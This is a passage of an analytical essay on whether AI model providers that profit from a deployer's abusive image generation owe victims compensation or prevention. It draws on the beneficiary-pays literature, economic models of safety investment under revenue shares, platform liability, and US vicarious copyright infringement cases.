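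Someone has to feed the neighbour in that story, so the benefit only determines who should do it. Butt's next case, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, involves no emergency. A man pays builders £500 to resurface his drive, but an enemy of his swaps a note, and the builders resurface his neighbour's drive while the neighbour is away. Fullinwider thinks the neighbour owes nothing, because they never asked for a new drive. Butt replies that if the neighbour would happily have paid £200 for it, they can give the man £200 and be no worse off than if the enemy had done nothing. The neighbour can owe no more than their net gain.

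Butt's reason is that people who condemn a wrong but insist on keeping what they gained from it do not fully mean the condemnation. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), Butt adds that people may not choose to receive a benefit, but they do choose to keep it. In a new version of the story, the householder had meant to pay £1,000 for a hedge in the shape of a peacock, forgot to post the order, and got the peacock anyway through a similar trick at the neighbour's expense. When the neighbour knocks, the householder is holding an envelope containing the £1,000. Even then, Butt reports, audiences disagree sharply about whether the householder has to hand over the money.

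Goodin and Barry defend a similar limit in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* (2014). In their example, a man of 50 discovers that his father bribed a Harvard official to admit him, and that the applicant who lost the place has had a miserable life. Goodin and Barry think the man should give that applicant the cash value of what he gained from Harvard, and no more. If this doesn't cover the applicant's losses, and nobody who took part in the bribery can pay, they suggest spreading the remaining cost across the public.

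Goodin and Barry disagree with Butt about gains that no victim needs or can collect. If a fire destroyed the waiting list, so that the victim could be any of 1,000 rejected applicants, they say the man who benefited must still give up the gain. They also say that if ten people got in through bribes but only one applicant lost a place, all ten must give up their gains, and the surplus could pay for measures against bribery. Butt's principle requires payment only where it would lessen or repair the effects of the wrong.

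Payment terms affect this duty because they change how much the provider gains. Butt compares the beneficiary's position with one in which the wrong never happened, so the relevant amount is what the provider would lose if the abuse stopped. When abusers pay triple the ordinary price, that is about $3,100 a month under the revenue share, $1,200 under metered pricing and nothing under the flat licence. The provider can also subtract its costs. If computing costs 2 cents an image, the 40,000 abusive images cost the provider $800, which leaves a gain of about $2,300 under the revenue share, a gain of $400 under metered pricing and a loss of $800 under the flat licence.

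Philosophers disagree about whether a wrongdoer's intention to benefit someone affects what that person owes. This matters for revenue shares because both companies intend the provider to gain from every sale. According to Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* (2019), Tom Parr holds that a benefit is morally tainted when the wrongdoer meant the recipient to have it. Unterreiner objects with the case of a gangster who leaves his profits in trust for his granddaughter, only for a crooked lawyer to steal the money and buy a chalet. The gangster never meant the lawyer to have the money, yet the lawyer has no better right to it than the granddaughter would have had. Goodin and Barry also reject the idea that a wrongdoer's intentions can increase what a beneficiary owes. If they are right, the provider owes its gain because of where the money came from, whether or not the contract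 promised it a share.

### Paying more than the gain

Avia Pasternak argued in 2014 that people who choose to benefit from a wrong can owe more than they gained. In her example, which Unterreiner describes, a company knowingly buys from an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights, which lowers the company's costs. She argues that the company itself wrongs the workers by accepting this benefit. If the factory can't pay them full compensation, she thinks it reasonable to make the company pay them more than it gained.

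The example is persuasive, but the company does more than benefit. Its orders help keep the factory running, and this contribution could explain why it owes so much. Unterreiner offers cases in which the beneficiary does not contribute to the wrong. A newspaper gains readers by opposing an unjust president, and a director's patriotic film sells more tickets after a terrorist attack. Both could have refused the money, yet it would be odd to make them give it up, and odder still to charge them a penalty as well. Unterreiner concludes that choosing to benefit is wrong only when the person mainly aims to use the injustice for their own advantage. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing* (2016), Goodin and Pasternak also focus on intention. They argue that even people who cannot avoid a benefit do wrong if they intend to profit in certain ways and act on that intention.

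Butt gives another reason why a beneficiary may owe more than the original sum. Someone who keeps the gain when it's clear that nobody else will help the victim becomes a wrongdoer too. The extra debt comes from the refusal to pay, so a beneficiary who pays promptly never incurs it.

Norbert Anwander, in *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005), denies that there is any duty not to benefit from injustice. He was answering the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who had written that people in rich countries have a duty not to contribute to, or profit from, the unjust impoverishment of others. Anwander accepts the duty not to contribute. People who profit from an unjust system usually support it as well, and on his view the harm to victims comes from that support. Benefiting can still create positive duties, or duties to do something for the victims, but Anwander thinks it is a mistake to understand them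 as compensation.

Other critics accept the duty only under certain conditions. Haydar and Øverland argue in *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) that innocent beneficiaries have a strong duty to give up their gains only if other factors are also present. Barry and Wiens (2014) hold that the gain matters when receiving and keeping it sustains the harm. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has challenged a common argument for the duties of people who innocently benefit from wrongs such as slavery and colonialism.

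Critics also ask why it should matter that a gain and a loss came from the same wrong. Suppose two people each come into $100, one through luck and the other through a theft that neither knew about. They are equally rich and equally innocent, so why should the victim have a claim on only one of them? *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström, 2017) defends the beneficiary pays principle against this objection. One possible answer is that returning the stolen $100 undoes part of the wrong, while a gift from the lucky person would only compensate for it. But this answer cannot support a debt larger than $100, because nothing distinguishes the two people once the beneficiary has returned the money.

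### From benefit to prevention

Suppose a gang keeps sabotaging a bakery's ovens, and a baker down the street gains $1,000 a month from the customers it loses. A florist on the same street gains nothing.

At first, the second baker thinks people have discovered her bread, and she has no duty to stop a crime she has no reason to suspect. Goodin and Barry do say that beneficiaries should take reasonable steps to find out whether their gains came from a wrong, which is the closest their argument comes to a duty to police. But the purpose of finding out is to settle a debt. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance that a $100,000 gain came from a bribe might, they suggest, give up $30,000. A provider could follow this advice without blocking any images. It could check a sample of the photo app's images, estimate how much of its own income came from abuse, and pay that amount to victims every month.

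The baker then learns about the gang, but she can't refuse the benefit without turning away hungry customers. On Butt's view, she may now owe her rival the profit. She should also call the police, but so should the florist if the florist knows as much as she does. Butt notes that many people think a passer-by must save a drowning person if it is easy and safe and nobody else can do it. The passer-by has this duty despite gaining nothing from the drowning, and the duty to call the police doesn't depend on benefiting either.

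Next, the gang offers the baker a cut of what it extorts from other shops, and she accepts it every month. If Pasternak is right, she wrongs the victims each time she takes a payment. But a duty not to benefit only requires her to refuse the money, and the gang could keep extorting the other shops even if she did.

Refusing a benefit can prevent harm when the benefit and the harm come from the same transaction. Cornell and Light's *Wrongful Benefit & Arctic Drilling* lists limits on the trade in "conflict diamonds" among the laws that seem to reflect a principle against profiting from wrongs. A jeweller who buys such diamonds cheaply gives money to an armed group that may spend it on more fighting. That is why the jeweller has to stop buying, and the same reason would apply to a jeweller who sold the diamonds at a loss.

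The photo app's provider, by contrast, could give up its income from abusive sales while its model kept making the images. It would still have the same duty to stop, like the printer who works for free.

A past gain can still help decide who pays for prevention. If the police can't catch the gang and the street needs a night watchman, it seems fair to ask the baker with an extra $1,000 a month to pay before asking the florist. As in the island story, someone has to help, and the benefit determines who. This reasoning would support spending a provider's income from abuse on better filters, though only up to the amount of that income and only after the provider has paid the victims what it owes them.

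### Donating the income from abuse

Suppose the provider with the revenue share gives its $3,100 to a medical charity every month. This is more than its net gain of $2,300, so it keeps no profit from the abuse. If the provider had contributed nothing to the abuse and nobody could trace the victims, Goodin and Barry would have little reason to object.

But some of the people in the images can come forward, and medical research does nothing to repair the harm to them. They have the first claim on the money. Even if the provider paid them the $3,100 instead, it would come to less than 8 cents an image, and one person's legal bill for getting pictures taken down could use up the whole sum. The limit on what a beneficiary owes applies only to those who did nothing except gain. A provider that knew about the abuse and kept making the images contributed to it, so it can owe the victims compensation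 for their losses, however small its gain.

The donation also doesn't prevent next month's images. But it removes the provider's financial reason for allowing them, since a provider that gives away all its income from abuse would save computing costs by blocking it. The provider could then no longer use lost income as an excuse for failing to block the abuse.

### Should profits and risks go together?

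Another argument for making providers pay is that whoever profits from an activity should carry its risks. Any business that lets strangers edit photographs will sometimes harm people, even if it takes care. The people in the photographs receive none of the profits, so it seems unfair to leave them with the losses. This argument covers accidents as well as wrongs, and under it a company could have to pay out more in a bad month than it earned.

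The argument that it is fair for those who profit from an activity to pay for the harm it does is a common defense of strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they caused even if they were not at fault. The philosopher Alexandra Couto (2017) compares strict liability with the beneficiary pays principle. Neither requires fault, but strict liability requires the person to have caused the harm. Without that requirement, the fairness argument would also apply to the cloud company, the provider's shareholders and the landlord of the app's office, who all earn something from the app. Butt observes that accident law hardly considers who benefited, and that it places losses on those who caused the accident, on a group such as motorists, or on society as a whole. Profit may help to explain why a careful business should pay for harm it caused, but it doesn't identify who caused the harm.

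The argument might also rest on fair play, the idea that people who enjoy the benefits of a joint effort should share its burdens. Pasternak (2017) argues in *Fair Play and Wrongful Benefits* that citizens have no such duty when their state produced the benefits through wrongdoing. Fair play is also about what partners owe each other, and the people in the abusive images never joined the venture; they object to being harmed by somebody else's business.

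If the fairness argument works, it supports dividing the cost of harm in proportion to profit, and a share of revenue is a poor measure of profit. Suppose the photo app takes in $100,000 a month, spends $75,000 on staff and advertising, and pays the provider $15,000, which leaves a profit of $10,000. The provider spends $10,000 on computing and keeps $5,000. If the harm costs the victims $6,000 a month, the provider would owe $900 based on its 15 percent of revenue, but $2,000 based on its third of the combined profit. It would also owe $2,000 if it earned the same profit from a flat licence or metered pricing.

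Prevention is harder to divide, because a provider with 1 percent of the profits may be the only company that can block an image before anyone sees it, and it would be absurd for it to block only 1 percent of the abuse. If the provider can run a filter for $500 a month and the app would have to spend $5,000 to do the same job, the provider should run it, whatever its share of the profits. The companies could then split the $500 in proportion to their profits.

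Providers that run at a loss are a problem for the argument. If the provider's computing cost $18,000 a month instead of $10,000, it would lose $3,000 on the photo app, and the argument, read literally, would assign it none of the risk. A company with patient investors could then harm people for years without owing them anything. A defender of the argument could count expected profits instead, since investors cover losses now because they hope to earn more later. That is more plausible, but it makes the victims' claim depend on a forecast of the provider's profits.

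An overall loss also doesn't show that the provider lost money on the abuse. It may spend billions on research and still make $2,300 a month from the photo app's abusive images, and on Butt's view it would have that $2,300 to give up. If each image costs 4 cents to make and the provider charges 3, it loses $400 a month on those images and has no gain to return, but it still has the same reasons to stop making them.

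## Does a revenue share make a provider more careful or less?

A provider may have the same duty to stop abuse under every contract, but the contract affects how much money it loses by doing so. With a revenue share, the provider earns more when the deployer's sales rise. This gives it a reason to make its model safer if customers pay more for a safer product, but also to tolerate abusers if they spend a lot.

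### When safety raises revenue

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari describe a provider and a deployer who improve the same product in turn and share the revenue. The equations come from their *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), where the companies invested in performance instead of safety.

The two companies first agree on the provider's share of revenue, *δ*. The provider then brings the model to a safety level *β*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀². The deployer raises this to a final level *β*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)². Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further step costs more than the one before. Revenue is *rβ*₁, so a product that is twice as safe earns twice as much. The companies' payoffs are:

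provider: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

deployer: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The deployer moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. It keeps (1 − *δ*)*r* from each extra unit of safety. Once it has added an amount *x*, the next unit costs it 2*c*₁*x*, so it stops when it has added (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁). It adds this amount however safe the model was when it arrived. Each unit of safety from the provider therefore raises final safety by one unit and earns the provider *δr*, and the provider stops at *δr*/(2*c*₀). Final safety is the sum of the two:

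*β*₁ = *δr*/(2*c*₀) + (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁)

A larger share always leads the provider to invest more and the deployer to invest less. Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1. With a 20 percent share, the provider contributes 0.1 and the deployer adds 0.4. With a 50 percent share, each contributes 0.25. Final safety is 0.5 in both cases, as it would be with any other share, but the share does affect the cost of reaching that level. Two companies that each contribute 0.25 spend 0.125 between them, while a deployer working alone would spend 0.25.

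If the provider can improve safety at half the deployer's cost (*c*₀ = 0.5), final safety is 0.60 with a 20 percent share and 0.75 with a 50 percent share. If the provider's costs were instead twice the deployer's, the same increase in its share would reduce final safety from 0.45 to 0.375. In this model, a larger share for the provider makes the product safer only if the provider can improve safety at a lower cost than the deployer. It probably can when one change to a model protects the users of a thousand applications, but a deployer may do better when safety depends on knowing its own customers.

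Under a flat licence, *δ* would be zero and the provider would receive a fixed payment. It would then invest nothing in safety, because it would already have its money.

### A safety rule that makes the product less safe

Suppose the provider's share is 50 percent, *r* and both cost figures are 1, and a regulator requires the deployer's final product to have a safety level of at least 0.49. The rule sets no requirement for the provider. It looks harmless because the companies already reach 0.50 without it.

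But the rule lets the provider save money by investing less. Without the rule, a provider that invested nothing would end up with a product at 0.25, because the deployer would still add only 0.25. With the rule, the deployer must make up any shortfall from the required 0.49 or leave the market. Adding the whole 0.49 costs the deployer 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays for a profit of 0.0049.

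| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 0.25 | 0 |
| Deployer's addition | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Provider's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Deployer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

In these figures, the provider's share is fixed at one half. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies instead set the share after they learn of the rule, and they choose the one that maximises their combined payoff. The provider's share rises to 87.75 percent, and final safety again falls to 0.49.

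A weaker rule can reduce safety by more than 0.01. With a 50 percent share, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the provider to stop investing, and final safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore make the product 24 percent less safe. With a 20 percent share, only minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 have this effect. A larger share makes the problem worse because the provider has more investment to withdraw and collects more of the revenue that the deployer's extra work brings in. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some minimum for the deployer alone will reduce safety. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect.

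Rules for both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires the provider to invest 0.5 in safety and the deployer to raise the final level to 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies would like to agree to this without a regulator, but the deployer would be tempted to cheat. Once the provider has invested 0.5, the deployer can raise its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only half of the 0.5 it promised. A contract might solve this problem if the provider could check the deployer's work, and a provider with a revenue share would have a reason to insist on checking.

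### When the companies negotiate fees later

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that sells a model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model reduces the agencies' costs, but they lose money or reputation when it makes mistakes. The provider bears none of these losses. Both the provider and the agencies can make mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training, with diminishing returns. The provider's data help every agency, but each agency's own data suit its needs better.

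In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then make their own safety investments and compete for customers. The model covers routine errors but excludes catastrophic risks, and it doesn't include a revenue share.

The provider invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because the firms keep part of the benefit. For example, if $100 of safety training would save the firms $150, but the provider could collect only half of those savings in higher fees, it would lose $25 by doing the training. The firms would be better off if they all paid a little more, but each negotiates alone. By contrast, the firms themselves generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because part of a safer firm's gain comes from taking customers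 from its competitors.

Tsoy compares token fees with a subscription under which firms pay for computing at cost and the provider makes its profit from a lump sum. The provider invests more in safety under the subscription because it collects more of the value it adds. A higher token price, unlike a lump sum, raises a firm's cost per sale, so a firm that agrees to it sells less and loses customers to other firms. Paying the provider an extra dollar through token prices therefore costs the firm more than a dollar, and it agrees to pay less. In Tsoy's formulas, if there are five firms with fairly similar products and each has as much bargaining power as the provider, the provider collects 50 cents of each dollar of value it adds for a firm under the subscription and about 43 cents under token fees. A revenue share might have the same drawback as token fees, since it also reduces what a firm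 keeps from each sale.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a lump sum gives the provider no reason to invest in safety, but in Tsoy's model it gives the provider a strong reason. The results differ because the companies in the first model agree on terms before the provider does its safety work, while those in Tsoy's model negotiate afterwards. A real flat-fee licence can resemble both, because extra safety work earns the provider nothing during the contract but may help it negotiate a higher fee at renewal.

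Tsoy also finds that minimum safety rules do not reduce investment. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the provider does, so when the provider does less, the product is less safe until a rule makes the deployer fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, firms aim for a total level of safety and make up any shortfall themselves, so a rule below that level changes nothing. A stricter rule doesn't lead the provider to cut back either, because firms that had to do more of the work would pay it lower fees.

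Which model is more realistic depends on what deployers can fix. A travel agency can train a chatbot on its own cancellation policy. A small photo app can block some requests but probably can't retrain an image model.

### When abuse raises revenue

In both models, somebody who pays for the product or earns money from it is better off when it is safer. That is doubtful for the photo app, because the people in the abusive images are not its customers and the people who make those images may be its best customers.

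Suppose that policing the app effectively would cost the provider $5,000 a month, and that abusers pay triple the ordinary price. Policing would also end the provider's income from abuse, and the size of that income depends on the contract. The last column of the table shows how much policing must reduce the provider's expected penalties before the provider gains from it.

| Contract | Cost of policing | Lost income | Policing pays if it avoids more than |
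|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Metered pricing | $5,000 | $1,200 | $6,200 |
| Revenue share | $5,000 | $3,100 | $8,100 |

Penalties here include fines, damages and business lost through bad publicity. If policing removed a 10 percent chance each month of a $70,000 penalty, it would save the provider $7,000 a month on average. Policing would then be worthwhile under the flat licence or metered pricing, but not under the revenue share.

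The revenue share does not always have the highest threshold. If the app charges everyone the same price per image, the threshold is $6,200 under both metered pricing and the revenue share. If the app sells subscriptions, the provider's share of what abusers pay is only $600, and the threshold under the revenue share falls to $5,600. Policing might also attract customers who had avoided the app because of its reputation. If policing brought in $20,700 of new ordinary sales, enough to replace what the abusers had paid, the revenue-share provider would lose no income and its threshold would be $5,000. If it brought in more, the share would give the provider a reason to police even without penalties, as in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

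The contract matters more when policing costs less. If one filter could protect ten similar apps for the same $5,000, policing would cost $500 per app, and the thresholds would be $500, $1,700 and $3,600. The revenue-share provider would need about seven times as much pressure as the flat-fee provider before policing was worth its cost. The contract makes no difference if the provider can end the abuse only by closing the app's account, because closing it costs the provider the same under all three contracts.

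### Making gatekeepers liable

Higher penalties for failing to police customers can make policing worthwhile. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who might be able to prevent misconduct but are not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. Kraakman's examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. These people are gatekeepers because they can prevent the wrong, so a provider can be a gatekeeper whether it charges a flat fee or takes a share of revenue.

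Gatekeeper liability would be unnecessary if wrongdoers always paid for the harm they caused. A photo app that had to compensate every victim in full would stop selling abusive images because they would be unprofitable. When the companies involved can pay, it may make little difference which one the law holds liable. Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider leaves safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

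This reasoning fails when the wrongdoer can't pay, which economists call being *judgment-proof*. If the app does $1 million of harm and has $50,000 in the bank, a court can order it to pay the full amount, but the victims will collect at most $50,000. The app's owners therefore have little reason to avoid the rest of the harm.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses this problem for an online platform that serves both safe and harmful firms and charges them for each interaction with a user. The platform can't tell the firms apart without paying for audits. When harmful firms can pay victims little or nothing, the platform audits only if its fee from a harmful interaction is less than the liability it expects from that interaction.

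Suppose, with invented numbers, that each interaction is worth $10 to a safe firm and $12 to a harmful one. An accident costs the victim $100 and happens in 2 percent of a safe firm's interactions and 30 percent of a harmful firm's, so each of the harmful firm's interactions does $30 of harm on average. If the firms can't pay damages, the platform charges $10, the most that safe firms will pay, and harmful firms pay it too. If the platform has no liability, it keeps the harmful firms and never audits. It starts auditing once its liability per accident exceeds about $33, because its average liability for a harmful firm's interaction, 30 percent of that amount, is then more than the $10 fee.

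Hua and Spier argue that the best level of liability can be less than the full harm. If the platform had to pay the full $100 per accident, it would lose $20 on each harmful interaction, which is $30 in expected damages minus its $10 fee. Society would lose $18, the $30 in expected harm minus the firm's $12 gain, so the platform would spend too much on audits. A liability of about $93 would lower the platform's loss to the same $18. This calculation counts the wrongdoer's gain as a benefit to society, which is hard to accept when the gain comes from selling sexual images of people who never consented. If that gain is not counted, society loses $30, and even full liability leads to too little auditing, because the platform's fee still reduces its own loss to $20.

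If the firms can pay something for each accident, the platform may be able to keep harmful firms out through its prices. Suppose the firms can pay $10 per accident. An interaction is then worth $9.80 to a safe firm and $9 to a harmful one, so a price of $9.80 drives the harmful firms away without any audits. If one firm in ten is harmful, the platform earns more by charging $9 and serving everyone, but liability of just over $6 per accident would make the higher price more profitable.

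A flat fee doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hua and Spier get the same results when the platform charges a lump-sum membership fee only to the firms it keeps, because it still loses the fee when it blocks a firm. A non-refundable application fee works better, since harmful firms that expect the platform to catch them have less reason to apply. They also assume that the platform can't charge a firm more after learning that the firm is harmful. If it could, it would have a stronger reason to keep that firm, and the law would need to impose more liability. A provider that took a higher percentage from the photo app's loosely filtered tier would be in this position.

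The case for liability also depends on who suffers the harm. When the victims are customers who understand the risks and can see how well the platform polices its firms, they pay less for risky products. The platform then loses money by neglecting safety, and Hua and Spier find that it needs no extra liability. Someone whose photograph a stranger uploads to the app isn't buying anything, so they can't respond this way. Provider liability is therefore easier to justify for abusive images than for a travel chatbot's mistakes, which affect the agency's own customers.

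However, Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, finds that sellers invest less in safety when their platform takes on liability, so requiring platforms to be liable can leave consumers better or worse off. The gains from liability are larger when the platform can screen out sellers who couldn't pay damages, because liability encourages it to do so. A platform that blocks safe firms by mistake loses their fees, which weakens its reason to audit. Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without such mistakes.

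### What real companies do

All these results come from theoretical models, and none of the authors tests them against the behaviour of AI providers. Providers' published terms allow only a rough check. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's optional looser image filter both came with per-token prices, so metered pricing is compatible with both strict and looser controls, but neither example can show what a revenue share would do.

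Online platforms offer some indirect evidence. Hua and Spier note that US platforms have broad immunity from users' lawsuits, yet LinkedIn uses automatic and manual investigations to remove scams, and Amazon employs machine-learning scientists and investigators to detect fraud. In their basic model, a platform with no liability wouldn't audit at all, so concern for reputation or other pressures must explain at least some of this work. Even so, American consumers reported losing more than $1.2 billion in 2022 to fraud that began on social media, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures that Hua and Spier cite.

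A better test would compare how quickly a single provider acted on similar reports of abuse about deployers that paid by the token and deployers that paid a share of their revenue. Even then, the provider might have vetted its revenue-share partners more carefully before signing them, which could make the revenue share look safer than it is.

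## Why does copyright law ask whether a defendant profited directly?

In American copyright law, taking a percentage of a business's revenue can help make a provider liable for the business's infringement, even if the provider neither knew about it nor wanted it. Under the rule on *vicarious infringement*, a company is liable for someone else's copying if it had the right and ability to control the copying and received a direct financial benefit from it.

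Many people could stop an infringer if they tried, including the landlord of a shop that sells pirated records. It would be harsh to make all of them pay for copying they knew nothing about. Requiring a direct benefit limits liability to those with a stake in the infringer's business.

A company can also be liable for *contributory infringement*. Until 2026, lower courts applied this to anyone who knew about infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Contributory infringement doesn't require payment, although payment can be evidence of the defendant's intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Copyright Act sets no standard for either kind of liability, so judges have developed both.

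### Landlords, dance halls and a record counter

The test grew out of two groups of older cases. Courts did not hold a landlord liable for a tenant's infringement if the landlord charged a fixed rent, did not know about the infringement, did not supervise the tenant, and did not contribute to the infringement or gain from it in any other way. But courts repeatedly held dance-hall owners liable when bands played songs without permission, even if the owners did not know which songs the bands would play. The music brought in customers, which increased the owners' income.

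A dispute about pirated records fell between the two. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two nearby states, decided it in *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Company* (1963). The defendant, the department store chain H. L. Green, let another company, Jalen, run the record departments in 23 of its stores. Jalen bought the stock and supervised the sales staff. It also manufactured records of popular songs without a licence. In return, Green received only a share of Jalen's gross receipts, 10 percent under some of the agreements and 12 percent under others.

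Customers could not tell the two companies apart, because their money went into Green's cash registers, their receipts carried Green's name, and Jalen's name appeared nowhere in the stores. Green could dismiss any of Jalen's staff, who had to obey its rules.

The trial judge found that Green did not know the records were unlicensed, and dismissed the claim against it. The Second Circuit reversed. It thought Green was closer to an employer, who is liable for what employees do at work, than to a landlord. Green could supervise the record departments. It also took a cut of every sale, including sales of pirated records, which gave it "a most definite financial interest" in how well Jalen did.

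The judges also had practical reasons for holding Green liable. Green could police Jalen, and liability would encourage it to do so. If constant checking was too expensive, Green could make Jalen promise to cover its losses, as it had already done. The judges thought that if Jalen went bankrupt, Green should bear the loss instead of the songs' owners. They also worried that large stores would otherwise set up "dummy" concessions, ignore what they sold, and collect the proceeds of infringement without being liable.

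Green could be liable for more than it gained. The law at the time set a royalty of 2 cents for each song on each record. If a bootleg album with 12 unlicensed songs sold for $1, Green would have received at most 12 cents, but the royalties would have been 24 cents. The beneficiary pays principle, as Butt defends it, could not justify making Green pay the full 24 cents, because it never requires beneficiaries to pay more than they gained.

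It is hard to tell how much the percentage mattered, because Green also had so much control. Croft (1964), in *Copyrights-Liability of Store Owner for Sale of Infringing Phonograph Records by Concessionaire*, thought a fixed rent would have made the case more like the landlord cases. Croft added that a percentage rent would still have created "a crucial issue" if Green had leased Jalen a whole store. But Croft noted that Green must have profited from shoppers who came in for the records, and it would have done so under a fixed rent too. Green's power to police did not depend on the percentage either, because it came from Green's rules and its right to dismiss staff.

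### From a commission to a "draw"

In 1971 the Second Circuit turned this reasoning into the two-part test that courts still use. Congress left the test alone when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. In a report that year, a House committee described liability for the owners of performance venues more broadly, saying that "either direct or indirect benefit from the infringing performance" could be enough (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

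Cherry Auction, which ran a flea market in Fresno, California, later argued that only a commission should count as direct profit. It charged vendors a daily rent for their booths, and some vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The county sheriff had reportedly seized more than 38,000 of these in a 1991 raid. Cherry Auction said it was no more than a landlord because it took no commission on the counterfeit sales.

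The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that argument in *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc* (1996). Cherry Auction also earned money from entrance fees, parking and food, and the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for shoppers. It had enough control because it could expel any vendor for any reason. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that the record company's allegations were true.

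Napster was a free service that let people copy music files from one another's computers. In 2001 the same court nevertheless found that Napster probably had a direct financial benefit, because pirated music attracted users and the company's future revenue depended on attracting more. Napster could block people who shared pirated files but rarely did. The court concluded that a company is liable if it ignores detectable infringement for the sake of profit, according to the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*.

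The Ninth Circuit's *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) showed that this reasoning can also apply to businesses whose value does not depend entirely on infringement. Many lawyers had thought otherwise, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Copyright Alert*. The science-fiction writer Harlan Ellison had sued America Online (AOL) because its subscribers could read pirated copies of his stories in an online discussion group. The trial judge thought the group was too small a part of AOL's business to count. The appeal judges replied that a draw need not be "substantial." The infringement only had to cause some financial benefit, however small a part of the company's profits.

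AOL still defeated the vicarious claim because there was no evidence that customers had joined for the pirated stories or left when AOL blocked the group. A "direct" benefit had come to mean one that the infringement caused, even if the money did not come from an infringing sale. Copyright owners can therefore sue businesses that take no commission, but they have to prove why customers came. A commission makes the benefit easier to prove, because the business is paid for each infringing sale.

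The Ninth Circuit's *17.20 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction that the court revised in December 2025, keeps the causal test. Under its commentary, a client does not benefit directly from a website developer's unlicensed use of photographs just because the developer saved the licence fee.

### Flat fees and the safe harbour

In 1998 Congress put a similar test into a law that protects online services from copyright claims. Section 512(c) of the Copyright Act covers companies that store material for their users, such as video sites. To keep this protection, or *safe harbour*, a host must promptly remove infringing material it learns about and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringement. Under section 512(c)(1)(B), a host also loses the protection if it receives "a financial benefit directly attributable to the infringing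 activity" and has the right and ability to control that activity.

The Senate committee's report on the bill said that a legitimate service would generally not receive such a benefit if infringers made the same kind of payment as everyone else. Set-up fees, flat periodic payments, and charges based on the length of a message or the time a user spent connected would not ordinarily count. But any of these fees could count if the value of the service lay in providing access to infringing material. A House committee used nearly the same words.

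Charges based on the length of a message resemble charges per token, so the report gives some support to providers that charge by usage. A literal reading might also excuse a commission that is the same percentage of every sale. But Green took the same percentage of bootleg and legitimate sales, and its commission is the standard example of a direct benefit.

Courts have made the safe harbour easier to keep by reading "control" narrowly. As Ochoa explains, they require "something more" than the power to remove material. Otherwise, a host could lose its protection for being able to delete files, which the statute requires it to do. A host with only that power could take a percentage and still be protected. An AI provider may not qualify for the safe harbour at all, because section 512(c) covers material stored for users, and a model generates new material.

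### Profit as evidence of intent

In contributory infringement cases, how a company earns money can help show what it intended. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. Sony earned money from every recorder it sold, whatever the buyer did with it, but the Supreme Court did not infer intent from sales alone. The Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a television programme to watch later.

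*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) involved free software that people used mainly to share pirated music and films. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. It relied on evidence that the software's distributors had tried to attract former Napster users, had not tried to develop filters, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software.

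The Court thought this evidence, taken together, made the companies' aim "unmistakable." But it said that neither the advertising model nor the lack of filters would be enough on its own to infer unlawful intent. This limit matters to AI providers because most of them earn more when people use their models more.

Earlier in the same case, an appeals court had rejected vicarious liability because, according to a case summary on Open Casebook, the companies had no right or ability to supervise how people used the software. Income that grew with infringement could not make up for this lack of control.

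### *Cox v. Sony*

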